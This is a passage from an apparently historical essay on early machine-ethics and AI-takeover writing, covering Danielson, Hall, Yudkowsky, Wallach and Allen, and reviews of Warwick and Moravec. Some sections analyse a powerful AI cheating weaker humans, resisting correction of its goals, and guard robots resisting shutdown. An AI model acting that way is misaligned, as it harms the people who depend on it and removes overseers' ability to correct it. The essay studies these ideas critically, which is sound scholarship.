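Two of his designs did well. The conditional cooperator, based on a principle of the philosopher David Gauthier, cooperates with anyone who would cooperate in return and cheats everyone else. The reciprocal cooperator is stricter and cooperates only with players that would also cheat it back if it cheated them, so it cheats any program that always cooperates.

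If each program plays once against each of the four types, including its own copy, it scores as follows:

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always cheats | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Always cheats | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
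| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Danielson's central thesis in *Artificial Morality* is that agents bound by moral principles are rational because they do better than amoral ones in tests that matter. Both of his programs beat the cheat, even though no game is ever repeated.

The table also shows that the winner leads only because it cheats the one program that trusts everybody. Without that program, the two cooperators tie on 7 points, so the ranking depends on which other programs are playing. Danielson was aware that this was awkward, and followed his chapter on reciprocal cooperation with one called "A Moral Monster?".

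The result also depends on the players being able to read each other, which people can't do reliably. Software comes closer, since two companies could publish the code of their trading programs, but a dishonest company might publish one program and run another. And reading the code helps only if the reader can work out what it will do, which is easy for a program of a few lines but very hard for a machine that learns.

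Danielson later wrote in an encyclopedia article, also titled *Artificial Morality*, that in his 1992 book he had expected ethics to solve problems that game theory considers impossible, and that more recent work had lowered those expectations. In repeated games, infinitely many strategies are stable once enough players follow them, so no tournament can pick out one correct morality. He added that such experiments tend to favour reciprocity and fairness at the expense of altruism, which should worry anyone who hopes powerful machines will look after people who have nothing to offer them.

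The book found some academic readers. Bovens (1993) reviewed it briefly in *Book note*, for the journal *Political Studies*. *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) used the reciprocal cooperator to simulate how moral rules interact in contracts and competition. Danielson's robots were a method for studying morality, so readers could find them useful without believing in superintelligence.

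### Hall's case for a machine conscience

In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) accepted Moravec and Kurzweil's forecast that computers would match people and then surpass them. "*We* will all too soon be the lower-order creatures," he wrote, so people had better teach the machines their responsibilities while it was still possible.

Hall started with a theory of where human morality comes from. Children pick up moral rules much as they pick up grammar, because the brain comes ready to learn a code from the society around it. These rules often tell people to act against their own interest and even against common sense. Hall argued that the rules survive because groups that follow them escape traps like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and so grow, win wars and attract imitators.

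Nobody in the group has to understand why a rule works. Suppose a village's religion bans fishing in spring, when the fish spawn. The hungry villagers see no sense in the ban, but in 20 years they still have fish and their neighbours have none. Hall said that the codes are smarter than the people. He therefore distrusted anyone who wanted to replace inherited morality with fresh calculation, especially since people who revise their own rules usually begin with the inconvenient ones.

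This theory led him to reject rules like Asimov's, which treat humans as a special case. He thought a machine cleverer than its makers would find the loopholes in such a rule, reinterpret it or reprogram itself, and would keep the rule only if it saw its own reasons to. Hall therefore wanted to give machines a universal ethics that would be as valuable to them as to people, which he compared to giving them a conscience. He thought machines would eventually evolve consciences by themselves, but only after many societies of AIs had wasted their time fighting each other and died out. He didn't want to wait for that, and concluded that if people could build machines morally better than themselves, they had a duty to do it.

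The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, published a notice saying that its chairman, Eric Drexler, strongly recommended the essay. The institute also asked readers whether Hall should expand it into a book. Peter Voss, another associate of the institute, was much more critical. In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, he complained of vague and shifting definitions and accused Hall of confusing description with prescription. He also objected that Hall condemned self-interest, denied that reason could derive a morality, and underrated the importance of consciousness and high-level intelligence.

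Voss was right to distinguish description from prescription. Hall explained why some moral codes spread, but a code can spread without being good. Hall himself noted that slavery had been common in history and that societies that ranked people had been viable. Voss pointed out that Hall implied a goal, the dynamism of the group, without clearly defining or justifying it. A society of machines that expanded across the planet and left no room for people might meet that goal. Voss's complaint about reason is less convincing, because no philosopher has yet derived a morality from reason alone that other philosophers accept.

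In a December 2006 lecture, also titled *Ethics for Machines*, Hall gave a sharper account of the problem. Hall described a simplified AI with two parts: a world model that predicts what each possible action would lead to, and a utility function that scores those predictions as good or bad. The AI can improve its world model by checking predictions against what happens, but it can't check its utility function this way, because its only standard for what is good is the utility function it already has. De Garis had encountered the same difficulty in 1989 and concluded that no safeguard would last.

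Hall looked for invariants, traits that a machine would keep however often it redesigned itself. Hall listed love of knowledge, self-interest, a trustworthiness that others can verify, and a long planning horizon. A chess program that looks only one move ahead, for example, will take a defended pawn with its queen and then lose the queen. A machine that understands why this happens has no reason to shorten its own planning horizon.

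A self-improving machine would plausibly keep these traits. But it could have all of them and still not care about people at all, just as a patient, well-informed and honest landlord may still evict a tenant who can't pay.

### The optimism of *Beyond AI*

The publisher's page for Hall (2007), *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine*, describes the book as a layperson's guide to developments in AI. Its twentieth chapter, *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, sets out Hall's hopes at length. In it, Hall called an AI without a conscience a superhuman psychopath and thought it almost certain that someone would build one, probably within two decades. He argued that armies would not want a machine that questioned orders on moral grounds, and that companies would want one that made money. He found it natural that most AI research ignored moral design, since making a machine intelligent was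 hard enough and "there is time enough to worry about the brakes after the engine is working".

He was still optimistic, mainly because he thought that morality comes with understanding. He argued that career criminals tend to be less intelligent than average, and that honest dealing pays in the long run. Humans start life selfish and have to grow out of it, whereas engineers could build AIs that are nice from the start. AIs also need not inherit sexual jealousy or the deference to authority that leads people to do terrible things when ordered to. And because they might live indefinitely, they would have a strong reason to protect their reputations.

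Peter McCluskey (2007), in a review also titled *Beyond AI*, liked Hall's use of game theory and evolution to discuss ethics but found the optimism overstated. The point about criminals is reassuring only if their number is what matters. One fairly clever criminal with enough power, such as Mao, can do more harm than all the burglars in the world.

Hall also relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. You spend eight hours making 64 widgets while Joe makes eight doohickeys, and then you swap 12 widgets for all his doohickeys. The trade saves you half an hour of work and saves Joe four hours. Hall concluded that however productive AIs became, they would still gain from trading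 with people.

The sums are right, but they assume that you can't take Joe's workshop. If you could take it and copy yourself, as software can, your copy would make 64 widgets there in a day, which is worth much more to you than half an hour. Hall himself had supplied the premise for this objection in a section headed "The Bad News", where he observed that an agent with any goal will serve it better by controlling a resource than by leaving it to an agent with a different goal.

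### What happens when the machines are unequal

Hall made a larger concession in the same section, writing that AIs might differ in ability far more than humans do, and that this could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours. McCluskey was most disappointed that Hall then seemed to dismiss the danger, calling the idea of a single AI taking over the world by its own efforts "ludicrous".

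Hall doubted a sudden takeover for several reasons. By his estimate, only the ten or so fastest supercomputers of 2007 could have run an AI of human ability, and nobody had the software. The first AI computer scientist would be just one more in a field that already had many. He expected about a decade to pass between the first general AIs able to improve themselves and ones significantly more capable than people. In support of this view, he predicted that early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but AI was writing useful software while most trucks still had human drivers.

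McCluskey granted that Hall probably had plausible grounds for rejecting the fastest scenarios, but his own objection also applies to slower ones. He argued that if AIs improve at different rates for long enough, some will end up far ahead of the rest, and most of what Hall wrote about ethics will no longer apply. He asked whether Neanderthals would have survived if they had learned to trade with modern humans, and said he didn't know. Two years earlier, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had raised a related worry in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). He argued that the social contract had gradually moved towards equality and that machines could reverse this by ending the roughly equal distribution of intelligence.

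McCluskey offered no model, but a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can serve as one. Suppose two players meet every day, with the same payoffs as before. If one cheats, the other never cooperates with it again, and the cheater gets *p* points a day from then on. If the players are equals, *p* is 1, because both cheat after the first offence. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to tomorrow compared with today. If *w* is 0.9, a point tomorrow is worth 0.9 points today.

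A player who always cooperates gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A player who cheats on the first day gets 5 and then *p* for ever, which adds up to 5 + *pw*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good as cheating if

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *pw*/(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* ≥ 2/(5 − *p*).

Between equals, with *p* at 1, the weight on tomorrow, *w*, has to be at least 0.5 for honesty to be worth as much as cheating, so even a fairly impatient player will be honest. If *w* is 0.9, honesty is worth 30 points and cheating only 14.

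Now suppose one player is much stronger. Its victim can refuse to deal with it, but the stronger player can find other partners or take what it wants by force, so the punishment hurts less and *p* goes up. The weight on tomorrow has to be at least 0.67 when *p* is 2, and at least 0.8 when *p* is 2.5. When *p* reaches 3, the weight has to be 1, which means caring about the distant future exactly as much as about today. At any lower weight, cheating still pays more than honesty. It is worth 32 points against 30 when *w* is 0.9, and 302 against 300 when *w* is 0.99.

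This weakens one of Hall's better arguments. He expected AIs to behave well because they would live long and plan far ahead, which in the model means *w* is close to 1. Patience makes an AI more honest if its victims can punish it. If they can't, a very patient AI has the same reason to cheat as an impatient one, because either comes out 2 points ahead by cheating.

Hall could have replied with his prediction that AIs would keep track of each other in great detail and form communities of honest dealers. A large enough community could punish even a strong cheat and bring *p* back down. This would protect people only if the other AIs were strong enough together to restrain the offender and cared when the victim was human. Neither condition follows from game theory. Hall came close to admitting the second problem near the end of his chapter, where he imagined AIs refusing to deal with humans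 because humans were the least honest creatures around. He thought people would deserve this, though he hoped they would learn from the machines instead.

### Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky had proposed a different answer to the problem of the utility function six years before *Beyond AI*. In April 2001 the Singularity Institute, the small organisation he worked for, announced that an "open commentary" version of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was available to "the academic and futurist communities". *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity.

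According to the Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote about how to design a machine's goal system. He wanted to know how a machine could recover if its programmers had made a mistake about its goals. He did not try to explain how to make a machine intelligent or list the goals it should have.

Suppose a delivery robot's goal is to get parcels to customers, and it plans to drive down the High Street. If the High Street is closed, the robot learns this and picks another route, so ordinary learning can correct a mistake about how to reach a goal. But suppose the programmer defined a delivery as a parcel leaving the van. As the robot learns more, it will get better at throwing parcels into the road. It will also have a reason to resist having the definition corrected, because it would then throw fewer parcels.

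Yudkowsky's solution was for the machine to treat its stated goals as an imperfect description of what it ought to pursue. It would take the programmers' words, and any corrections they made, as evidence about the right goal. It would also consider how its goals had come about, so that it could discount anything that resulted from a mistake. According to the Alignment Forum summary, such a goal system could overcome errors in its top-level goals, its own structure and its underlying philosophy. As an extra safeguard, Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which an AI about to improve itself very rapidly would hold off, when asked, until the programmers had caught up.

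This answers de Garis, because a machine that accepts its highest goals may be mistaken can look to the people who wrote them for guidance. But someone still has to tell it what counts as evidence of their intentions, and a mistake there might be just as hard to fix. The pause has a similar weakness, since only a machine that already wants to cooperate will agree to wait. Yudkowsky described a design and had no working system to test.

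Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected instead to the text's neglect of politics, which he called a fundamental error. Yudkowsky had written that he would expect any regulations Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable", and he considered regulation unnecessary. Hibbard later urged a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. He had a point, because even a perfect design for a Friendly AI doesn't protect anyone from a company or an army that doesn't use it.

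### *Moral Machines*

Wallach and Allen wrote about much less impressive machines. One of their examples was the 2003 American power blackout, in which software at power plants started shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to step in. They predicted that within a few years a computer acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Tony Beavers, reviewing the book for *Philosophy Now*, took their message to be that work on machine morality should not wait for the threat of robot domination (Beavers, in *Moral Machines*).

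They aimed for what they called functional morality, which a machine has if it monitors and adjusts its own behaviour to account for the harm it may cause or the duties it may neglect. The machine need not be conscious or have free will. This standard let them discuss artificial moral agents as an engineering problem without settling whether a machine can really be responsible for anything. Wallach (2010) compared such agents to chess programs, which can win tournaments without ever getting the credit.

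Most of the book is about how to build them. Suppose a robot brings medicine to an old woman at home, and she refuses to take it. In a top-down design, the robot starts from an ethical theory, such as doing whatever produces the most good, and computes what the theory requires. It would have to predict how insisting, giving up or calling a doctor would affect everyone concerned, while the woman waits. A bottom-up design lets the robot learn good behaviour as a child does, or produces that behaviour by simulated evolution. This may well work, but the robot's makers may not know exactly what it has learned.

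Wallach and Allen thought neither approach would succeed alone. They judged that ethical theories required too much computation to apply in real time, and doubted that anyone could reduce ethics to a consistent set of laws. They recommended a hybrid and used virtue ethics as a guide, since people acquire virtues by practice but can also reason about them.

Beavers called the book a must-read, but the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was more critical. The reviewer was probably Danielson, since he cited Danielson's papers when referring to his own research. He praised the general framework but thought the authors had given up on top-down design too soon. Two computer scientists, Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, had already programmed the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of a good act but not as the means to it. Their program could also produce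 reasons for its choices that people could follow.

He also objected to the assumption that a machine in a risky job needs moral judgement. Engineers can often keep it away from people or leave a person in control. He compared a lift to a robot train that never has to choose whom to run over, because nobody can stand on its track. He also saw no reason for machines to copy human morality, which treats all moral agents as equals. A soldier may sometimes kill in self-defence, but a military robot has no such excuse because it is expendable. He thought that people's experience with dogs, which can follow some rules while their owners remain responsible, would be a more useful model for the foreseeable future.

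*Moral Machines* devotes little space to takeover. Wallach said that one of the last chapter's three parts dealt with the Singularity, the idea that superhuman AI will bring change too fast for people to follow. He and Allen wrote that there were very few articles on building moral decision-making into machines compared with the "flood of writing" on speculative futures. If they were right, the practical subject was the neglected one by 2009, at least by number of articles. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) wrote that he was sceptical about the Singularity and that even machines capable of following moral principles seemed a remote prospect.

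### Which book was first?

Michael Anissimov, who wrote a blog about the future of technology, called *Moral Machines* the first published book to focus exclusively on Friendly AI. Hall corrected him on the Foresight Institute's website, writing that the first book "dealing exclusively with these issues" was *Beyond AI*, which had come out about two years earlier.

Hall was right about the dates but wrong to say "exclusively". According to McCluskey, the first two thirds of *Beyond AI* survey the state of AI and guess when it will take off, and the publisher's description gives much the same impression. *Moral Machines* is almost entirely about machine ethics, but most of it has nothing to do with superintelligence, so it is hardly a book on Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense. Wallach, more carefully, called it the first book to map a new field, which he said went by several names, including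 machine ethics and Friendly AI.

Among the books discussed so far, the answer changes with the definition:

| What counts as first | Earliest candidate | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| A non-fiction book that warns of losing control over machines | Wiener, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) | It is short, and much of it is about religion |
| A book mainly about machine takeover as a danger | Warwick, *March of the Machines* (1997) | Moravec had described a peaceful takeover in 1988 |
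| A book on building agents that act on moral principles | Danielson, *Artificial Morality* (1992) | The agents are tiny programs in abstract games |
| A book-length text on making advanced AI benevolent | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | It appeared only online |
| A printed book on making advanced AI benevolent | Hall, *Beyond AI* (2007) | Most of it is a survey of AI |
| A survey of machine ethics as a field | Wallach and Allen, *Moral Machines* (2009) | It says little about superintelligence |

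Danielson has the best claim to having written the first book on machine ethics, as opposed to robot takeover. His programs are crude, but they choose their actions by principles, and his book came out 15 years before Hall's. Some later scholars credit him with naming the field. Okamoto, for example, cites him in *Clockwork Courage* for the term "artificial morality". Danielson had forerunners outside non-fiction books. His encyclopedia article mentions an essay on ethical robots by the cybernetics pioneer Warren McCulloch, and Michael Frayn's comic novel *The Tin Men* (1965), in which researchers test the altruism of robots in life rafts.

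Hall, a computer scientist with a strong interest in machine ethics, seems not to have known of Danielson's book when he wrote his essay in 2000, although Danielson, a philosopher, had published it with a major academic press eight years earlier. Hall stated that there had been "virtually no research in machine ethics at all", and his long list of references includes Axelrod but not Danielson, whose whole book was about the same game. *Machine Ethics*, a later anthology edited by Anderson and Anderson, still presented the subject as a new field of research, although it included work by Danielson, Hall, and Wallach and Allen. Academics have an obvious incentive to call their field new, but Hall's omission is harder to explain that way. If Danielson did write the Notre Dame review, he recommended *Moral Machines* as an introduction to an "emerging field" 17 years after his own book.

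## How the takeover books were received, 1997 to 2025

A political science journal briefly reviewed Danielson's *Artificial Morality*. The *New Statesman* and *New Scientist* reviewed Warwick's *March of the Machines* within ten weeks of its going on sale. By 2000, reviewers had also discussed it, or its revised edition, in journals of cybernetics and physiology and in a cryonics magazine. Nearly all of Warwick's reviewers thought he was wrong. Reviewers were less critical of Moravec and Kurzweil, who expected much the same machines.

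### The reviews of Warwick

Don Braben complained in *New Scientist* in May 1997 that Warwick's whole thesis depended on intelligence, yet Warwick had failed to define it. Braben opened with a dig at specialists, who he said "love to share dire predictions" because their perspective is limited. That may well be true of specialists, but it doesn't show that any particular prediction is wrong.

The complaint about intelligence is more serious. Andrew, the friendliest of the reviewers, noticed that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate. If so, more intelligent machines will dominate people by definition, and Warwick has to show that machines are gaining that kind of intelligence. His evidence was that they calculate faster and remember more, but a pocket calculator does long division better than almost anyone and has no power over people.

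Warwick offered a definition three years later, in his book *QI*. According to the review in Times Higher Education, he now thought that intelligence was subjective and had many dimensions, and he proposed a "hypersphere" test that people could tailor to their own requirements. This probably made matters worse, because Warwick had been giving dates for when machines would pass humans, and without a single scale there is no one moment when that happens. He could have answered more simply that machines can outperform people without anyone defining intelligence. Kasparov lost his match to Deep Blue on 11 May 1997, the day after the date on Braben's review, and nobody had to define talent at chess first. Similarly, Warwick's automatic missile system would take decisions away from generals because it was quick.

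John Durant also mentioned Deep Blue in his *New Statesman* review that April. Warwick had written that the computer let Kasparov win their 1996 match, having shown him in the first game which of them was really better. Deep Blue did win that game, but it could not have known who Kasparov was or wanted to let him win. Durant wrote that there was rather a lot of this sort of thing in the book, and he couldn't tell how seriously Warwick meant it. If Warwick was joking, the joke hurt his case, because machines' motives were the weakest part of his argument and he needed readers to trust him on them.

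Durant thought that "we use the machines; they don't use us". Warwick could have agreed that this was true in 1997, since he was predicting that it would change. He reasoned that programs that happen to resist deletion will outlast those that don't, even if none of them have feelings.

Durant also wondered why Warwick carried on with his research if robots were about to take over. Warwick gave Salon a partial answer in 1999, saying that he was looking for ways to increase human brainpower "with a view to maybe save the world". That aim justifies the implants but not the Seven Dwarfs, which he valued precisely because they learned things nobody had programmed. To justify those, he would have had to argue that other laboratories would carry on even if his in Reading stopped. Weapons designers make the same argument, and it may be true, but by Warwick's own account this reasoning leads to the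 takeover.

In 2000, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva wrote in *Human Physiology* that Warwick's robot rebellion was "grossly exaggerated". They denied that machines were rivals, calling them "man-made human organs" that extend what people can do, which is roughly the view Butler had reached by 1865. They expected people to program AIs with human goals. They accepted that a few AIs might go wrong, but saw no great difference between this and a few humans being maniacs.

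The comparison with organs fits a crane, which does nothing until the driver moves a lever. But Warwick's examples were machines that act before anybody has decided anything, which a person's hand rarely does. The comparison with maniacs has a similar flaw, because a faulty program can copy itself on to a million computers overnight, which no maniac can do.

Medvedev and Aldasheva also argued that if some machines rebelled, people could use other machines against them. Andrew had made a similar point when he criticized Warwick for comparing a growing network of machines with a brain confined to a skull. Andrew thought the real contest would be between a breakaway faction of machines and human brains working with "loyal or enslaved machines", which made a takeover seem rather less likely to him.

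This is a much better objection than the one about organs, but it works only if the loyal machines stay loyal. Suppose a firm sells the same guard robot to a million households, and a flaw in how it learns makes it resist anyone who tries to switch it off. An owner whose robot resists can't rely on a neighbour's robot for help, because that one has the same flaw.

Thomas Donaldson also thought people would keep some obedient robots. He reviewed the revised edition in Cryonics (1999), the magazine of Alcor, an American organisation that freezes people after death, hoping later medicine can revive them. He had a personal interest in the question, remarking that if Warwick was right, cryonicists might as well forget their hopes. He liked the chapters on the Reading robots but called the argument for a takeover "almost laughable".

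His reason was that the cleverest people don't run the world. He wrote that no scientist with a Nobel prize had ever led a nation. The Romans kept educated Greek slaves to teach their children and advise the emperor, and those slaves never revolted or took control.

Roman history is less helpful here than Donaldson supposed. Under the emperor Claudius, two former slaves, Narcissus and Pallas, ran much of the imperial administration and became very rich. They had no need to revolt, because the emperor depended on them. Warwick unexpectedly supports Donaldson's main point, though, because his own superhuman, with 1,000 times the normal brain power, ends up at the bottom of the Thames.

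Donaldson added that desires don't come automatically with intelligence, and that people would control a robot's desires more firmly than any Roman controlled a slave's. Whitby made a related complaint the following year. Earlier in the review, Donaldson had praised neural networks, programs that learn from examples, because they cope with the real world better than other programs do. He said in brackets that his own point about desires was presumably true even of them. Much of his argument depends on that assumption, because nobody writes a neural network's aims into it line by line, and its builders have to watch it to find out what they have made.

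He also wanted robots to consult people before acting outside a fixed area, and to ask in advance if they foresaw an emergency that would leave no time for questions. Warwick would have answered that competition would discourage this, since an army that insists on consultation will be slower than one that doesn't.

Andrew took the warning more seriously than the others did but still thought Warwick was "jumping the gun". He doubted that machine learning came close to the flexibility of living things, and he thought simulated evolution took place in worlds with little relation to the real one. He worried more about disasters short of a takeover. Governments might use machines in human wars. People might play down harmful side effects because the benefits came first, as they had with the car. They might also come to depend on reliable machines and then meet an unforeseen bug. His example was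 the millennium bug, the widely predicted failure of programs that would mistake 2000 for 1900. These disasters don't require a machine with a will to survive, and they are closer to Wiener's worries than to Warwick's.

In October 1999 Yudkowsky, then 20, praised Warwick's attitude in a mailing-list comment on the Salon profile. He wrote that he "would not fear the outcome" if everyone else could look forward to machines cleverer than people as eagerly as Warwick did. Jim Fehlinger replied by copying out part of Warwick's chapter on the year 2050, in which machines geld their human labourers, work them for almost 16 hours a day and usually send them to the incinerator before they turn 30. Yudkowsky had perhaps not read the book, and was presumably responding to the cheerful man in the profile, who wanted to merge with machines.

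John Grigg then summarised Donaldson's review for the same list and said he found it very reassuring. He apologised for raising a subject that members had already discussed many times, so this small group was not neglecting the question.

### Attacks on the man

In 1995 *The Independent* covered Warwick's British Association talk, describing him as one of Britain's leading experts in cybernetics and comparing his machines to the Terminator. In 1999, after he had received an implant, *Salon* called him the futurist British newspapers were most likely to quote on computers conquering the world. It also quoted the *Guardian*, which had called the implant "a stunt in cybernetics", and the *Glasgow Herald*, which had described him as a "publicity-hungry scientist" with party tricks. *Wired* put him on its cover in February 2000.

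The Register (2001), a British technology news site that had already mocked Warwick, responded to that cover with a second article. By its own account, the site listed his failed experiments, questioned his habit of exaggerating the significance of his other experiments, and published fellow academics' opinions of his work. It also reported efforts to remove him from the British Association's list of competent spokespeople.

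Some of this criticism bears on Warwick's argument. He offered his robots as evidence that machines can learn in ways their makers don't control, so if he exaggerated what they did, the evidence is weaker. Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, correctly pointed out that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have had the same effect as the chip in his arm, but this has no bearing on whether a government can lose control of an automated missile system.

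Simon Colton wrote on behalf of the committee that ran Britain's oldest and largest AI society, whose full name is the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour. The committee was appalled that the Royal Institution had invited Warwick to give its Christmas lectures for children, a series Michael Faraday started in 1825. It called Warwick "a masterful self-publicist" and his influence a danger to the public perception of science.

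Colton came closest to answering the forecast when he said that most AI researchers did not share it. That may well be true, but he cited no survey and gave no reason why the forecast was wrong. He put Warwick in the same class as the mathematician Roger Penrose, who held that computers would never be intelligent, and compared both men to astrologers. He said that AI researchers discouraged people like Warwick by not making predictions about the long-term future of AI, but this left such predictions to Warwick.

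Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000) reported that the committee had considered stronger measures. The committee discussed and rejected a complaint to the advertising regulator about the Royal Institution's description of Warwick as an AI expert. It was also thinking of holding a "robots won't rule" conference, which would have addressed the argument. The Royal Institution said it had received 28 complaints, a number of them remarkably similar. Its director of operations thought that part of the robotics world "has it in for Kevin".

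Times Higher Education's *In the news* (2000) reported that some scientists called Warwick a "buffoon". At the Edinburgh Book Festival that year, the feminist writer Andrea Dworkin directed a remark about mad scientists at him. A parent who had taken a son to all of the lectures defended Warwick in a letter to the editor, Times Higher Education's *A Christmas cheer* (2001). The parent called the lectures balanced and complained that academics seem to criticise any scientist who reaches a wide audience.

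Sian Griffiths, who reviewed *QI* for the same paper, was fairer to Warwick than most. She thought the takeover idea sounded "supremely silly" when put baldly, but she found a lot of sense in the book, especially about IQ tests. She noted that he had left school at 16 to work for British Telecom and had little respect for the academic establishment. She suggested this might be why he pushed his arguments to extremes, a habit that had hurt his standing with more cautious colleagues.

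### The reviews of Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec made a forecast at least as extreme as Warwick's, but he was not a celebrity. *Book Reviews of ROBOT*, a list on his university's website, has 18 entries dated from autumn 1998 to May 2000, including ones from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *Wired* and *Nature*. The list is good evidence that the book received attention, and the reviews show what educated readers found plausible or absurd. But they can't show whether anyone changed their research, because a review doesn't record what its readers did afterwards.

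In a very favourable *Nature* review, *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* (Casti 1999), John Casti of the Santa Fe Institute recommended both *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to anyone who wanted a "mind-expanding account" of intelligent machines. He also accepted the reasoning behind the books' predicted dates. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that in an evolutionary process such as the development of computers, each advance shortens the wait for the next. Casti wrote that computers had taken 90 years to reach their first million instructions per second, and now took a day to add another million. He thought all the available evidence supported the law, and that anyone who accepted it should regard the replacement of humans as imminent.

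His figures measure speed, and he did not ask who would write the software. He wasn't alarmed either, and left readers to decide whether Moravec's plan to upload everyone was a nightmare or a utopia.

Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, did ask about software. He wrote that natural selection took about a billion years to produce human vision, and that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov but could not move its own pieces, which any child can do. He added that programs lacked common sense. Even the most trivial everyday inference may draw on anything a person knows, and programmers could cope only by limiting a program to a narrow set of facts. As a result, he said, the best medical program would prescribe penicillin for a broken bicycle. He also saw no profit in a robot that could do everything a human can, because unskilled labour already produces humans cheaply.

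Holt also objected to uploading on philosophical grounds. Moravec's plan assumes that a mind is a program that could run on any hardware. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had shown that, under a suitable interpretation, the changing states of a waterfall count as running any program, so on Moravec's view a waterfall might have a mind. Moravec cheerfully accepted this and extended it to rocks. Holt asked why, in that case, robots should bother turning the universe into mind.

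James Case (2000), reviewing the book for mathematicians in *Progress in Robotics*, was more interested in jobs than in superminds. He thought it likely that within Moravec's 40-year timeframe most workers would be unemployable at any wage. Moravec pictured employment as a triangle, with robots entering at the broad base of low-paid work and pushing people upwards. Case thought computers were instead already removing skilled production workers and middle managers, leaving the jobs above and below. He also recognised the limits of the robots of the day, noting that one company's customer had got rid of its robot after a month because it blundered down a staircase in a marked no-robot zone.

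Kirkus Reviews (1998) relayed Moravec's hope that robots might be the greatest benefactors humanity had ever known. Brian Shock, who reviewed Moravec and Kurzweil for *Cryonics* in the same issue as Donaldson's piece, was less comfortable. Moravec had promised in *Mind Children* that people could keep up by uploading themselves, but Shock thought he seemed to suggest in *Robot* that they should get out of the way, and that the robots might preserve the Earth as a wildlife park for only decades or centuries. Shock preferred Kurzweil's future, though he suspected that a reader's view of humanity's prospects depended less on knowledge than on "our current dosage of Prozac".

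Moravec had drawn ridicule too. Holt recalled a *Washington Post* reviewer who called *Mind Children* the most lurid book Harvard University Press had ever published. But his critics mostly attacked his ideas. That might be because his robots were more respected, because university presses published him, or because he predicted a happy ending, though the reviews don't show which.

### The Indiana symposium and Bill Joy

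Rob Kling, who studied the social effects of computing at Indiana University, thought the new books should be debated publicly. On 6 March 1999 he held a symposium there called "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", and more than 300 people packed the auditorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*. The symposium covered Moravec's and Kurzweil's books and a third by Neil Gershenfeld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

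Kling asked of superintelligent machines, "Do they grow, do they spring up or are they built by companies?" He argued that companies wanted machines for specific, limited jobs and that there was very little demand for general intelligence. A car factory, for example, wants an arm that can weld doors and doesn't need it to hold a conversation. Kling added that the books skipped the problems caused by people's dependence on "dumb" systems. Like Andrew, he gave the millennium bug as his example.

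This was an accurate description of the market in 1999, when most of the companies that had sold AI in the 1980s were gone. It was weaker as a forecast, because customers can't ask for a product they have never seen. An office manager in 1970 bought typewriters, adding machines and filing cabinets, and wasn't asking for one machine that could do the work of all three and also play chess. Offices bought such a machine when a cheap one appeared, partly because one general machine costs less than several specialized ones. The same thing happened with AI in the 2020s, when programs that could draft letters, translate and write software went on sale.

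Gary Chapman, who wrote the *Los Angeles Times* article, put more weight on an argument by the philosopher John Searle. Searle held that computers only follow instructions for manipulating symbols, whereas brains work with meaning. Chapman called this a devastating reply to Moravec and Kurzweil. The argument is certainly a problem for anyone who hopes to live on as a program, but it does little to rule out a takeover, since a machine that launches missiles is just as dangerous if it doesn't know what a missile is.

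Chapman also quoted Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin. Kuipers considered AI one of the half-dozen greatest scientific challenges and thought people must pursue it. But he said that knowing how to split atoms was no reason to build a nuclear arsenal that could destroy life. So at least one leading AI researcher was willing to discuss the danger with a journalist in 1999, though he had no research programme to offer.

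The best-known response to Kurzweil and Moravec came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he wrote that a conversation with Kurzweil had made him take the machines they predicted seriously, and that the prospect frightened him. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves, and might let a small group do enormous harm with only knowledge, not rare materials or large factories. He proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous lines of research.

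Joy was much harder to dismiss than Warwick because he had spent his career building computer systems that people relied on. That April he appeared with Kurzweil and Moravec at a Stanford symposium, organised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, on whether spiritual robots would replace humanity by 2100.

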